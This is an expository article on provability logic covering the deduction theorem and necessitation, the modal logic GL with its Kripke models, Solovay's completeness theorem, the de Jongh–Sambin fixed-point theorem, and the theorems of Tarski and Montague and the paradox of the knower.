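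Hakli and Negri object to defining derivations from assumptions in a way that lets necessitation apply to any line. The original axiomatic systems had no assumptions, so every line of a proof was a theorem, and necessitation could safely apply to any of them. Because assumptions need not be theorems, Hakli and Negri permit the step from φ to □φ only when the derivation of φ uses no assumptions. With this restriction, the deduction theorem holds in its usual form.

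To see why, we put "A →" in front of every line of a derivation of B from A. We then have to show that each new line is a theorem.

- If the line was A, the new line is A → A.
- If the line was an axiom φ, then A → φ follows from φ.
- If the line ψ came from φ and φ → ψ by modus ponens, then A → φ and A → (φ → ψ) give A → ψ.
- If the line □φ came from φ by necessitation, then φ is a theorem, because the restricted rule allows nothing else. So □φ is a theorem too, and A → □φ follows.

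Without the restriction, the last case fails. If φ depended on A, we would have only A → φ. Necessitation would turn this into □(A → φ), and D2 would then give □A → □φ, but we would need A → □φ. Line 8 of the puzzle fails for this reason.

Hakli and Negri also answer the objection that their restriction is an arbitrary repair. Universal generalisation, the rule of first-order logic that leads from φ(x) to ∀x φ(x), has the same kind of restriction, since φ(x) must not depend on an assumption about x. If we prove something about an arbitrary number x, we may conclude that it holds for all numbers, but we may not assume that x is even and conclude that all numbers are even. *Does FS Violate the Deduction Theorem?* (2013), a post on a blog about mathematical philosophy, points out that if ∀x φ(x) followed from the assumption φ(x), the deduction theorem would imply that whenever one thing has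 a property, everything has it.

The restriction is now common in computer-checked logic. Both *A Henkin-style completeness proof for the modal logic S5* (2019) and *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) apply necessitation only to formulas derived without assumptions, and both have the ordinary deduction theorem.

Wen (2020), in *Some Common Mistakes in the Teaching and Textbooks of Modal Logic*, collects six definitions of derivation from premises and proves that three of them are equivalent. One is Hakli and Negri's. Another, the most popular, defines "B follows from Γ" to mean that some finite conjunction of premises in Γ implies B as a theorem. This makes the deduction theorem true almost by definition, but Wen points out that it also makes the theorem useless in practice, because we can no longer prove A → B by assuming A and working towards B. The third drops necessitation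 and instead adds every axiom with any number of boxes in front, which leaves modus ponens as the only rule. According to Hakli and Negri, Craig Smoryński suggested this approach in a survey of modal logic and self-reference.

### Treating assumptions as axioms

The other convention keeps necessitation unrestricted and changes the deduction theorem instead. Assuming A then means adding it to the axioms of the logic, so A counts as provable as well as true.

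Modal logicians describe the difference in terms of possible worlds, where □A is true at a world if A is true at every world accessible from it. Wen (2019), in *Modal Logic via Global Consequence*, gives the two definitions:

- B is a *local* consequence of A if B is true at every world where A is true.
- B is a *global* consequence of A if, in every model where A is true at all worlds, B is true at all worlds.

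□A is a global consequence of A, because if A is true at all worlds, it is true at all accessible ones. It is not a local consequence, since A can be true at one world and false at another accessible from it. Without assumptions, local and global consequence give the same theorems.

Melvin Fitting, in a 2007 handbook chapter that Hakli and Negri discuss, explains why one might want both global and local premises. If we assume that it is raining, we do not want to conclude that it is necessarily raining. But if we add a general principle such as □X → X to study a stronger logic, we do want necessitation to apply to it. Fitting therefore divides a derivation into two parts. The first uses only global premises and allows necessitation, while the second can also use local premises but does not allow necessitation.

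Under the global convention, deriving B from A does not establish A → B. For every logic that has counterparts of D1, D2 and D3, including GL, the logic of PA's provability, Wen gives the correct version:

B is derivable from A if and only if (A ∧ □A) → B is a theorem.

Adding □A to the assumption A is enough, however many times the derivation uses necessitation. Suppose that (A ∧ □A) → φ is a theorem and that the next line of the derivation is □φ. By D1 and D2, (□A ∧ □□A) → □φ is a theorem. Since □A implies □□A by D3, □A → □φ is a theorem, so □φ follows from A ∧ □A. Without D3, we may also need □□A, □□□A and so on, depending on how many times the derivation applies necessitation.

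Now the puzzle has a correct version. Assume □C → C as an extra axiom in the global sense. Necessitation may then be applied to line 7, line 8 follows, and the ten lines do lead to C. The corrected deduction theorem gives

((□C → C) ∧ □(□C → C)) → C.

PA proves this for every C. By the internal version of Löb's theorem, □(□C → C) implies □C, which together with □C → C gives C.

The formula does not imply that 2 = 1, because its second premise, that PA proves □C → C, is false when C is 2 = 1. When C is ⊥, the formula becomes (Con(PA) ∧ □Con(PA)) → ⊥. That is, if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. So the correct version of the argument for 2 = 1 yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as a statement that PA can prove.

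Hakli and Negri prefer the local convention because deductive reasoning should lead from true premises to true conclusions, and unrestricted necessitation does not always do so. That is a good reason to use the local convention for assumptions that may merely happen to be true, and it also matches PA + A when the box still refers to PA. But the global convention is consistent too, and a commenter on the 2013 blog post noted that Elliott Mendelson's standard logic textbook treats universal generalisation in the corresponding way. The puzzle's argument is wrong because it mixes the conventions, using unrestricted necessitation to reach C and then a deduction theorem that holds only if necessitation is restricted.

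Recent algebraic work studies which modal logics have a deduction theorem under the global convention, but it uses "local" and "global" in another sense. A logic has a global deduction theorem if a single formula, such as (A ∧ □A) → B, works in every case, and a local one if the formula may vary, for example in its number of boxes. GL has a global deduction theorem, while K, the basic modal logic with counterparts of D1 and D2 but not D3, has only a local one.

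A logic has at least a local deduction theorem if □(A ∧ B) is always equivalent to □A ∧ □B, as it is for provability in PA. A logic without this property may have no deduction theorem at all. Krawczyk (2023), in *Deduction Theorem in Congruential Modal Logics*, found as many such logics as there are real numbers. Gyenis, Molnár and Öztürk (2026), in *More on modal logics and deduction*, show that the property is not necessary by constructing equally many logics that have a global deduction theorem but whose modal operator cannot be redefined in terms of one with this property. They also prove that no first-order axioms pick out exactly the algebras corresponding to logics with a local deduction theorem.

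### Rules of proof and rules of inference

Philosophers call the two kinds of rule behind this puzzle *rules of inference* and *rules of proof*. A rule of inference can be applied to any premises, including assumptions and what follows from them, whereas a rule of proof can be applied only to theorems. The 2013 blog post credits the distinction to Timothy Smiley's *Relative necessity*, a 1963 paper about the logic of obligation and necessity.

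Modus ponens is a rule of inference. Necessitation is a rule of proof, and so is Löb's theorem when read as a rule from □φ → φ to φ. Removing a box is also a rule of proof, since PA is Σ1-sound and therefore proves φ whenever it proves □φ. If we used any rule of proof as a rule of inference, the deduction theorem would turn it into an implication that PA does not prove in general.

| Rule | Correct for theorems of PA? | Implication it would give if used under assumptions | Example that PA does not prove |
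|---|---|---|---|
| From φ to □φ | Yes | φ → □φ | φ is Con(PA) |
| From □φ → φ to φ | Yes | (□φ → φ) → φ | φ is 2 = 1 |
| From □φ to φ | Yes | □φ → φ | φ is ⊥ |

D'Anna's comparison of the two theorems shows that Löb's theorem is treated as a rule of inference in the puzzle, and the failure at line 8 shows that necessitation is too.

These two mistakes are closely connected, as one can see in a logic where neither is a mistake. *A new calculus for intuitionistic Strong Löb logic* (2023) studies a system that has the puzzle's formula, (□φ → φ) → φ, as an axiom. The system also proves φ → □φ, so anything derived from an assumption may be boxed, and line 8 causes no difficulty. In classical logic, the axiom (□φ → φ) → φ would make everything "provable", because substituting ⊥ for φ gives ¬¬□⊥ and hence □⊥. Intuitionistic logic does not allow the step from ¬¬□⊥ to □⊥, so the box can keep a nontrivial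 meaning there. But it cannot mean provability in PA, because PA does not prove Con(PA) → □Con(PA).

Specialists also sometimes confuse the two kinds of rule. *Does FS Violate the Deduction Theorem?* responds to four philosophers who wrote that FS, a formal theory of truth, must give up the deduction theorem. They reasoned that FS has a rule leading from A to "A is true", which the deduction theorem would turn into an implication, making the theory trivial. But the rule applies only to theorems of FS, so the implication does not follow, and FS keeps its deduction theorem.

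## What are the laws of provability, and what do they say about self-referring sentences?

The arguments so far have relied on the derivability conditions for the box and on Löb's theorem. The modal logic GL turns these into a system of axioms and rules, and Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that no laws of provability are missing from it. We can also use GL to solve many self-referring sentences, roughly as we use algebra to solve equations, by finding an equivalent sentence that does not refer to itself.

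### The axioms and rules of GL

The formulas of GL contain letters p, q, r and so on, which stand for arbitrary sentences, together with ⊥, the usual connectives and the box. The axioms are:

- all tautologies of propositional logic
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the counterpart of D2
- □(□A → A) → □A, the internal version of Löb's theorem, now called Löb's axiom.

The rules are modus ponens and necessitation, which applies only to theorems.

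The list omits □A → □□A, the counterpart of D3, because it follows from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives it by applying Löb's axiom to the formula A ∧ □A, abbreviated here as B.

1. B implies A, so □B → □A.
2. Therefore A → (□B → B). Given A and □B, step 1 yields □A, and A together with □A is B.
3. By necessitation and the second axiom, □A → □(□B → B).
4. By Löb's axiom, □(□B → B) → □B, so □A → □B.
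5. B also implies □A, so □B → □□A. Hence □A → □□A.

GL derives □A → □□A from Löb's axiom, whereas in PA the proof of Löb's theorem used D3. Saitou and Noguchi call that derivation "a tedious puzzle" and add □A → □□A as an axiom in their computer-checked version of GL.

Reflection, □A → A, is not an axiom of GL, and adding it would make GL inconsistent for the same reason that a proof of □⊥ → ⊥ would make PA inconsistent. The larger logic GLS contains reflection, but it must omit necessitation, which the proof of inconsistency uses.

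Some theorems of GL have no counterpart in more familiar modal logics. Let ◇A abbreviate ¬□¬A, which means that PA does not refute A. GL proves □◇A → □B for all A and B, so if PA proves, for even one sentence A, that PA does not refute A, then PA proves every sentence. An inconsistent theory refutes every sentence, so a proof in PA that PA does not refute A would yield a proof in PA that PA is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

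### Kripke models

Finding a derivation in GL is often hard, and showing that none exists is harder. Kripke models, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke, make both tasks easier. A model consists of a set of worlds, an accessibility relation between them, and a specification of which sentence letters are true at which worlds. The connectives work as usual within each world, and □A is true at a world w exactly when A is true at every world accessible from w.

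At a world from which no world is accessible, □A is true for every A, including ⊥. PA cannot refute □⊥, so adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom gives a consistent theory. A world can be thought of as a situation that PA cannot rule out, even one that involves false claims about what PA proves.

Löb's axiom restricts the accessibility relation. It holds at every world, whatever the letters mean, exactly when the relation meets two conditions:

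- The relation is transitive, so if w sees v and v sees u, then w sees u.
- There is no infinite ascending chain, in which w₀ sees w₁, w₁ sees w₂, and so on forever.

The second condition implies that no world sees itself, because w, w, w, … would be such a chain.

To see why infinite chains are impossible, suppose there is one starting at w₀, and let p be false at the worlds in the chain and true everywhere else. Each world in the chain sees the next, where p is false, so □p is false and □p → p is true at every world in the chain. At the other worlds □p → p is true because p is. Since □p → p is true at every world, □(□p → p) is true at w₀. But □p is false at w₀, so Löb's axiom fails there.

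Suppose transitivity fails, so that w sees v and v sees u, but w does not see u. Let p be true at exactly the worlds that w sees. Then □p is true at w and false at v, so □p → □□p is false at w. Since this formula follows from Löb's axiom, some instance of the axiom must also fail.

Conversely, suppose that both conditions hold and □A is false at w. Then w sees a world where A is false. If that world sees another world where A is false, we move to that one, and so on. Because there are no infinite chains, this must stop at a world v where A is false but every world v sees makes A true. So □A is true at v, and □A → A is false there. By transitivity w sees v, so □(□A → A) is false at w, as Löb's axiom requires.

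A model with two worlds, w and v, refutes both p → □p and □p → p. In this model, w sees only v, v sees nothing, and p is true only at w.

| World | p | □p | p → □p | □p → p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | true | false | **false** | true |
| v | false | true | true | **false** |

Every theorem of GL is true at every world of every model that meets the two conditions, so neither implication is a theorem. In this model, p and □p have opposite truth values at both worlds, so p ↔ ¬□p is true at both. The letter p thus behaves like Gödel's sentence G, which refuted the same two implications for PA.

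Conversely, every formula that GL does not prove is false somewhere in a model of this kind. Krister Segerberg proved this in 1971, unaware that GL had anything to do with arithmetic, and Dick de Jongh and Kripke proved it independently. Segerberg also showed that finite tree-shaped models are sufficient. One can therefore check whether GL proves a formula by searching trees up to a certain depth for a counterexample.

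This correspondence fails for infinite sets of assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example ◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂) and so on. Any finite number of these can be true together at a world that begins a long enough chain, but making them all true would require an infinite chain, which no permitted model has. GL still derives no contradiction from them, because a derivation uses only finitely many assumptions.

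### Solovay's theorem

An arithmetical reading of a modal formula replaces each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and each box with PA's provability predicate. If * is a reading, A* is the resulting sentence. For example, if p stands for 0 = 0, the reading of □p is the sentence that PA proves 0 = 0. Solovay (1976), in *Provability interpretations of modal logic*, showed that GL is exactly the logic of what PA proves in this language:

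GL ⊢ A if and only if PA ⊢ A* for every reading *.

The left-to-right direction was already known. D2 and the internal version of Löb's theorem show that PA proves every reading of GL's axioms, and PA's theorems are closed under modus ponens and, by D1, under necessitation.

For the other direction, suppose that GL does not prove A. We need a reading under which PA does not prove A. By Segerberg's result, A is false at the root of some finite tree. Number the worlds 1 to n, with 1 as the root, and add a world 0 that sees all the others. Solovay built a copy of this model out of sentences about a function h, which moves up the tree from world to world.

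The function h starts at world 0 and goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3, … in order. Suppose h is at world i when it reaches a number that codes a PA proof of "h does not end up at j". If i sees j, h moves to j. Otherwise it stays at i. So h moves to a world only when PA proves that h will not stay there. This definition refers to h's own final position, so it requires the diagonal lemma. *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (2026) uses the lemma to obtain sentences λ₀, λ₁, …, where λⱼ means that h ends up at j.

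Because h only climbs and the model is finite, h must eventually stop. In fact, it never moves. If h moved and eventually stopped at some world j, it would have gone there because PA proved that it does not end up at j. PA would then have proved a false sentence, which is impossible because PA is sound. But PA cannot prove that h never moves, as *The Σ_1 Provability Logic of HA* (2014) notes. PA can prove the following two facts, which link h to the accessibility relation.

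- If h ends up at i, and i sees j, then PA does not prove that h ends up somewhere other than j. If it did, h would have moved on to j, since every theorem has arbitrarily long proofs and one of them would turn up after h reached i.
- If h ends up at i, and i is not 0, then PA proves that h ends up at one of the worlds i sees. PA can verify by calculation that h reaches i, after which h can only stay there or climb. And h went to i only because PA proved that it does not stay there.

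We interpret each letter p as "h ends up at a world where p is true". Then, for every formula B and every world i from 1 to n, PA proves λᵢ → B* if B is true at i, and λᵢ → ¬B* if B is false at i. The two facts above are used to prove the case where B begins with a box.

Since A is false at world 1, PA proves λ₁ → ¬A*. If PA also proved A*, it would prove ¬λ₁, the statement that h does not end up at 1. Since h is at 0, which sees 1, it would move to 1 on reaching that proof. But h never moves, so PA does not prove A*.

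The proof uses self-reference heavily, but the theorem can be proved without it. *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) does this by embedding finite models in arithmetic in a different way.

### What the theorem makes possible

Solovay's theorem lets one find unprovable sentences by drawing small models. Suppose a world sees two others, with p true at one and false at the other. Then □p and □¬p are both false at the first world, so GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p. By Solovay's theorem, there is a sentence S for which PA does not prove □S ∨ □¬S. PA can neither prove nor refute S, because if it did, then by D1 it would also prove □S or prove □¬S, and therefore □S ∨ □¬S.

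The theorem also isolates a decidable part of an undecidable theory, because an algorithm can determine, for every modal formula, whether PA proves all its readings. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and that every other problem solvable within such a limit reduces to it. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems can take exponential time in the worst case.

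Provability logic becomes undecidable when quantifiers are added. Valery Vardanyan showed in 1986 that no algorithm can even list the formulas of quantified modal logic whose every reading PA proves, so these formulas have no axiom system whose proofs an algorithm can check.

GL is the provability logic of many theories besides PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Solovay's theorem holds for every Σ1-sound theory with a suitable set of axioms and enough arithmetic to prove that 2ˣ exists for every x. PA therefore has the same provability logic as much stronger theories, such as set theory. For some weaker theories, the question is open. The provability predicate must also be a natural one, because predicates that break the derivability conditions follow other laws.

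A theory that is not Σ1-sound may prove more about its own provability than GL does. For example, PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent proves its own inconsistency, so its logic is GL plus the axiom □⊥. Saitou and Noguchi define the height of a theory as the smallest n for which the theory proves □ⁿ⊥, where □ means provability in that theory and □ⁿ is n boxes in a row. The logic of a theory with finite height n is GL plus □ⁿ⊥. If there is no such n, the logic is GL, even if the theory is not Σ1-sound. Albert Visser first proved this result.

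### Computer-checked proofs

Saitou and Noguchi completed a proof of Solovay's theorem in Lean on 6 April 2025. They know of no earlier computer-checked proof of the theorem or of any other result on the arithmetical side of provability logic.

Earlier projects dealt with GL as a modal logic. *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (Perini Brogi, 2021) verified that GL is complete for Kripke models, using another proof assistant, HOL Light. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022) added a program that searches for a proof of a given formula and can produce a countermodel if the search fails. Saitou and Noguchi implemented the same search method in Lean and proved that it always terminates. The HOL Light program has no termination proof within HOL Light, but unlike the Lean version, it works as a practical tool.

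Férée and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to check a published proof about GL, and they found and repaired an error in it.

Saitou and Noguchi wrote the code for Solovay's theorem without AI. For some later results they planned the proofs and stated the theorems themselves, then had Anthropic's model Claude fill in the details. In about three weeks they reorganised the code and verified most of a classification of all the logics that arise when one theory reasons about provability in another. Their Lean proof of a stronger form of Solovay's theorem, in which a single reading works for every formula A, is still incomplete. Under that reading, PA proves A* only if GL proves A.

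### The fixed-point theorem

The diagonal lemma shows that self-referring sentences exist, but not what they amount to. For many of them, a theorem that de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975 gives the answer. Let A(p) be a modal formula in which p occurs only inside boxes, such as ¬□p or □(p → q). Then there is a formula H, containing no p and no letters that are not in A(p), such that

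GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H).

H is the only solution to the equation p ↔ A(p), up to provable equivalence, and an algorithm can compute it. Saitou and Noguchi's Lean code includes both existence and uniqueness.

In the table below, ⊤ stands for any tautology.

| Equation | What the sentence asserts | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | I am not provable | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p | I am provable | ⊤ |
| p ↔ □¬p | I am refutable | □⊥ |
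| p ↔ ¬□¬p | I am not refutable | ⊥ |
| p ↔ □(p → q) | I provably imply q | □q |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | If I am provable, then q | □q → q |

The first row is Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to Con(PA). The second is Henkin's sentence, which PA proves. PA refutes the sentence in the fourth row, which asserts only that PA does not refute it.

The fifth row is Payor's sentence M. The last row is Löb's sentence L, so L is equivalent to □C → C, the hypothesis of his theorem. To check this solution, let p be □q → q. By Löb's axiom, □(□q → q) implies □q, and the converse is trivial, so □p is equivalent to □q. Therefore □p → q is equivalent to □q → q, which is p.

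Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes a simple recipe for finding solutions. If p occurs in only one outermost box:

1. Replace that box, with everything in it, by ⊤. The result no longer contains p.
2. Put this result in place of p in the original formula.

For □p → q, the first step gives ⊤ → q, which simplifies to q, and the second gives □q → q. For ¬□p, the first step gives ¬⊤, which simplifies to ⊥, and the second gives ¬□⊥. If there are several such boxes, the recipe removes them one at a time.

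Kripke models show why there cannot be two different solutions. Suppose that H and J both solve the equation and that they agree at every world w sees. Then any box containing H has the same value at w as the corresponding box containing J. Since p occurs only inside boxes, A(H) and A(J) agree at w, so H and J do too. The supposition about agreement holds trivially at worlds that see nothing, so by induction H and J agree at every world in the model.

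Uniqueness carries over to arithmetic. GL proves that if p ↔ A(p) is both true and provable, then p ↔ H. If PA proves S ↔ A(S) for an arithmetical sentence S, then by D1 PA also proves that this equivalence is provable, so PA proves S ↔ H. All Gödel sentences for the same provability predicate are equivalent to Con(PA), and hence to each other, even if they are constructed by different methods of self-reference.

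### Solving equations world by world

If p is the only letter in the equation, another method requires only a table of truth values. The method uses a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2, …, in which each world sees all the worlds with lower numbers. For example, world 0 sees nothing, and world 3 sees worlds 2, 1 and 0.

The calculation starts at the bottom.

1. At world 0 every box is true. Use this to work out A(p), and give p the same value.
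2. At each later world, □B is true if B is true at all lower worlds. Work out the boxes first, then A(p), and again give p the same value.
3. Stop when all the boxes have the same values as at the world below.

Stopping there is safe because the values cannot change afterwards. The calculation always ends because a box that becomes false stays false at all higher worlds, so each box changes at most once.

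For Gödel's equation, p ↔ ¬□p, the calculation goes as follows.

| World | □p | p (same value as ¬□p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |

At world 0, □p is true because there are no lower worlds, so p is false. World 1 sees world 0, where p is false, so □p is false and p is true. World 2 also sees world 0, so □p is false and p is true there too.

The final step is to find a formula without p that is true at the same worlds as p. The formula □⊥ is true only at world 0, because ⊥ is false at any world that another world can see. Similarly, □□⊥ is true only at worlds 0 and 1, and □ⁿ⊥ is true only at the lowest n worlds. So □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at world n, and combinations of such formulas can describe every pattern the method produces. In the table above, p is true everywhere except at world 0, so the solution is ¬□⊥.

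A single chain is enough even though models of GL can branch. The rank of a world in a finite model is the length of the longest chain of worlds that starts from it, not counting the world itself. A world of rank n sees at least one world of each lower rank and none of rank n or higher. A formula without letters therefore has the same value at all worlds of the same rank, and world n of the chain can represent them all. We still need the recipe above for an equation that contains another letter, such as q, because q can have different values at worlds of the same rank.

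Both the theorem and the method extend to several equations at once. Consider two sentences, where p asserts that q is provable, and q asserts that p is not provable:

p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p.

| World | □q | □p | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | false | true |

The first sentence is true only at world 0, so p is equivalent to □⊥. The second is true at world 2 and every world above it, so q is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA + Con(PA).

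The table also shows that p is false and q is true. Since PA is sound, □⊥, □□⊥ and all longer formulas of this form are false, as each one is at worlds high enough in the chain. The value a column settles on is therefore the sentence's truth value in arithmetic. Programs that choose their actions by proving things about each other give rise to systems of equations like this one.

### Why the liar is different

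If we replace "provable" with "true" in the last example, we get an old paradox in which one sentence says the other is true, and the other says the first is not. Neither can be true or false. The simplest version is the liar sentence, p ↔ ¬p.

The fixed-point theorem does not apply to the liar because p occurs outside a box. In the world-by-world method, the value of p at each world depends only on its values at lower worlds, and at world 0 it depends on nothing. The liar equation requires p to differ from itself at the same world, so it has no solution even at world 0.

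An equation can also have more than one solution. Every sentence is a solution to p ↔ p, the equation for a sentence that asserts its own truth, whereas Henkin's equation, p ↔ □p, has only one solution.

Curry's sentence differs from Löb's in the same way. The equation p ↔ (p → q) has no solution at a world where q is false, because p → q would be false there if p were true and true if p were false. Löb's sentence has a box around the inner p, and the resulting equation, p ↔ (□p → q), has the solution □q → q whether or not q is true.

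## What goes wrong when truth is replaced by provability?

The liar sentence has no solution, while Gödel's sentence is equivalent to Con(PA), so "true" and "provable" behave differently in self-referring sentences. They are easy to confuse all the same. PA's language has a formula for "φ is provable" but no obvious formula for "φ is true", and someone formalising an argument about truth may be tempted to write □φ for both. This amounts to assuming, for every sentence φ,

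φ ↔ □φ.

Gödel's sentence G is a counterexample to the assumption that φ ↔ □φ holds for every sentence φ. PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, so if G ↔ □G also held, □G would be equivalent to its own negation. The assumption combines two implications, □φ → φ and φ → □φ, which fail in different ways.

### The two directions of the equivalence

Every instance of reflection, □φ → φ, is true, but if PA proved them all, it would prove every φ, by Löb's theorem.

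The converse, φ → □φ, means that every truth has a proof. Con(PA) is a counterexample, and applying the assumption to it shows what follows:

1. Con(PA) → □Con(PA), by the assumption.
2. Con(PA) → ¬□Con(PA), by the internal version of the second incompleteness theorem.
3. Therefore ¬Con(PA), which is □⊥.

So if we add φ → □φ to PA for every φ, the resulting theory proves □⊥, the false claim that PA is inconsistent. The theory is still consistent. PA does not prove Con(PA), so PA + □⊥ is consistent, and it proves every instance of φ → □φ because PA proves □⊥ → □φ (an inconsistent theory proves everything). Over PA, the added axioms are therefore equivalent to the single sentence □⊥.

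It also matters which theory the box refers to once we have added new axioms.

| Added to PA, for every φ | □ means provability in PA | □ means provability in the enlarged theory |
|---|---|---|
| □φ → φ | Consistent, and every instance is true | Inconsistent |
| φ → □φ | Consistent, but proves that PA is inconsistent | Consistent, but proves its own inconsistency |
| φ ↔ □φ | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

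The bottom row is inconsistent even when □ means only provability in PA, because φ → □φ yields □⊥, and reflection then gives ⊥.

Kripke models of GL show the same difference. At a world with no successors, φ → □φ is true for every φ, but no world in a finite model makes □φ → φ true for every φ. At a world of rank n, it fails when φ is □ⁿ⊥, because □ⁿ⊥ is false there and □□ⁿ⊥ is true.

### Tarski's theorem

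Perhaps some other formula of arithmetic could express truth where □ fails. Alfred Tarski proved that none does. Let Tr(x) be any formula with one free variable, and apply the diagonal lemma to ¬Tr(x):

PA ⊢ λ ↔ ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝).

PA is sound, so this equivalence is true. Tr(⌜λ⌝) is therefore true exactly when λ is false, so Tr does not define truth. When Tr is the provability predicate, λ is Gödel's sentence, which is true but not provable.

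Saitou and Noguchi, who checked the theorem in Lean, derive it from the fact that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a formula Tr for which it proves φ ↔ Tr(⌜φ⌝) for every sentence φ of its language. Adding a new symbol for truth does not help, because the diagonal lemma also applies to formulas containing that symbol. Tarski's remedy was to define truth for a language only in a richer language.

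The theorem rules out a definition of truth that works for all sentences at once, but arithmetic can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. For example, there is a Σ1 formula that is true of exactly the codes of true Σ1 sentences.

Tarski's theorem also explains why the assumption φ ↔ □φ fails for PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) considers the hypothetical case where PA can prove or refute every sentence. It assumes that PA is ω-consistent, but Σ1-soundness is enough.

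- If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ by D1, and hence φ ↔ □φ.
- If PA refutes φ, then □φ is false, so by Σ1-soundness PA does not prove □φ. It must therefore refute □φ, and again it proves φ ↔ □φ.

If PA were complete, provability would meet Tarski's condition for a truth predicate, which is impossible. So PA is incomplete. Gödel knew of this connection and seems to have proved the undefinability of truth before Tarski did.

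### Montague's theorem

A truth predicate satisfies φ → Tr(φ) for every φ. (From here on, φ inside a predicate stands for the code of φ.) Provability satisfies only the corresponding rule, necessitation, which says that if φ is provable, so is Prov(φ). Some predicates N seem to satisfy both this weaker rule and reflection, N(φ) → φ. "Necessarily true" and "knowable" are candidates, since whatever is necessary or knowable is true, and theorems of arithmetic seem to be both.

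Richard Montague proved in 1963 that this is impossible. Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma, and suppose that

- T ⊢ N(φ) → φ for every sentence φ, and
- if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ N(φ).

Then T is inconsistent. The proof starts from a sentence D that asserts that N does not hold of it.

| Line | T proves | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D ↔ ¬N(D) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | N(D) → D | Reflection for D |
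| 3 | N(D) → ¬N(D) | Lines 2 and 1 |
| 4 | ¬N(D) | Line 3 |
| 5 | D | Lines 4 and 1 |
| 6 | N(D) | Line 5, with necessitation |
| 7 | ⊥ | Lines 4 and 6 |

This proof uses necessitation correctly, unlike the argument that 2 = 1. Line 5 is a theorem of T and depends on no undischarged assumptions, so even the strictest version of the rule permits line 6.

The proof uses no other property of N. It does not require counterparts of D2 and D3, so N need not respect modus ponens. The proof uses reflection only once, for the sentence D. If N is provability in PA, D is Gödel's sentence, and lines 1 to 5 are the earlier argument that PA does not prove □G → G.

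Montague's theorem implies that no consistent theory has a predicate satisfying φ ↔ Tr(φ) for all its sentences, because such a predicate would satisfy both reflection and necessitation. The theorem is stronger than that result because it replaces the implication φ → Tr(φ) with the weaker requirement that Tr(φ) is a theorem whenever φ is.

### The paradox of the knower

Necessitation is arguably too strong a rule for knowledge, since nobody knows every theorem, but a related paradox does not use it. David Kaplan and Montague published this paradox in 1960. They started from the surprise examination puzzle, in which a teacher announces that a test will fall on a day the pupils cannot predict.

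The informal version of the paradox concerns the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence". If it were false, somebody would know it, and since people can only know what is true, it would be true. So it must be true. But we have just proved it, so we know it, which makes it false.

The formal version has a predicate K for knowledge. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, lists three principles:

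- K(φ) → φ. What is known is true.
- K(K(φ) → φ). Each instance of that principle is itself known.
- If ψ is derivable from φ, then K(φ) → K(ψ).

Let λ be a sentence for which arithmetic proves λ ↔ ¬K(λ). Reflection for λ, K(λ) → λ, yields both ¬K(λ) and λ, as in lines 1 to 5 of Montague's proof. The derivation uses no other premise beyond arithmetic, so λ is derivable from K(λ) → λ. The second principle gives K(K(λ) → λ), and the third then gives K(λ), which contradicts ¬K(λ).

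The agent here has to know the consequences of what it knows, which is still an idealisation, and that its knowledge is true. It does not have to know every theorem of the theory that describes it. Grim reports that Robert Barnes simplified the assumptions further. If derivability covers the whole system, including K(φ) → φ, we can replace the second principle with the assumption that the agent knows one tautology. Since λ is a theorem of the system, it is derivable from that tautology, and K(λ) follows again.

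Belief, unlike knowledge, can be false, but giving up K(φ) → φ is not enough to avoid the problem. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) describes a similar impossibility result that Richmond Thomason published in 1980 for an idealised believer whose beliefs are closed under deduction. Löb's theorem shows how such results can arise. If a belief predicate B meets the three derivability conditions, the internal version of the theorem gives B(B(φ) → φ) → B(φ). An agent that believes, of every φ, "if I believe φ, then φ is true" therefore believes every φ.

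### Why S4 is consistent

S4 contains both of Montague's principles, reflection and necessitation. Yet it is consistent, and the proof is very short. Erase every box in a formula. The axioms of S4 then become tautologies:

- □A → A becomes A → A.
- □A → □□A also becomes A → A.
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B) becomes (A → B) → (A → B).

Modus ponens derives only tautologies from tautologies. Necessitation, which derives □A from A, changes nothing once we erase the boxes. So every theorem of S4 becomes a tautology, and since ⊥ is not a tautology, it is not a theorem. Grim credits Evan Conyers with a proof of this kind for arithmetic with an added modal operator.

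The method depends on the box being an operator, which attaches directly to a formula. If we erase the box from □A, the formula A remains. A predicate attaches to a name or a numeral, so if we erase N from N(⌜φ⌝), only the code number of φ remains, which is not a sentence.

This difference also stops Montague's proof in S4. The diagonal lemma works because a sentence can contain a numeral for its own code. No formula can contain itself as a proper part, and S4 has no numerals or codes that would let a formula refer to itself indirectly. Erasing the boxes from a theorem of S4 always leaves a tautology. S4 therefore cannot prove D ↔ ¬□D for any formula D, because erasing the boxes would leave a formula of the form E ↔ ¬E, which is never a tautology.

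Operators are not safe in general, however. The box of GL is an operator too, and GL proves

¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥.

The formula ¬□⊥ can therefore replace D. If we add reflection to GL, the seven lines of Montague's proof work without any predicate or code number.

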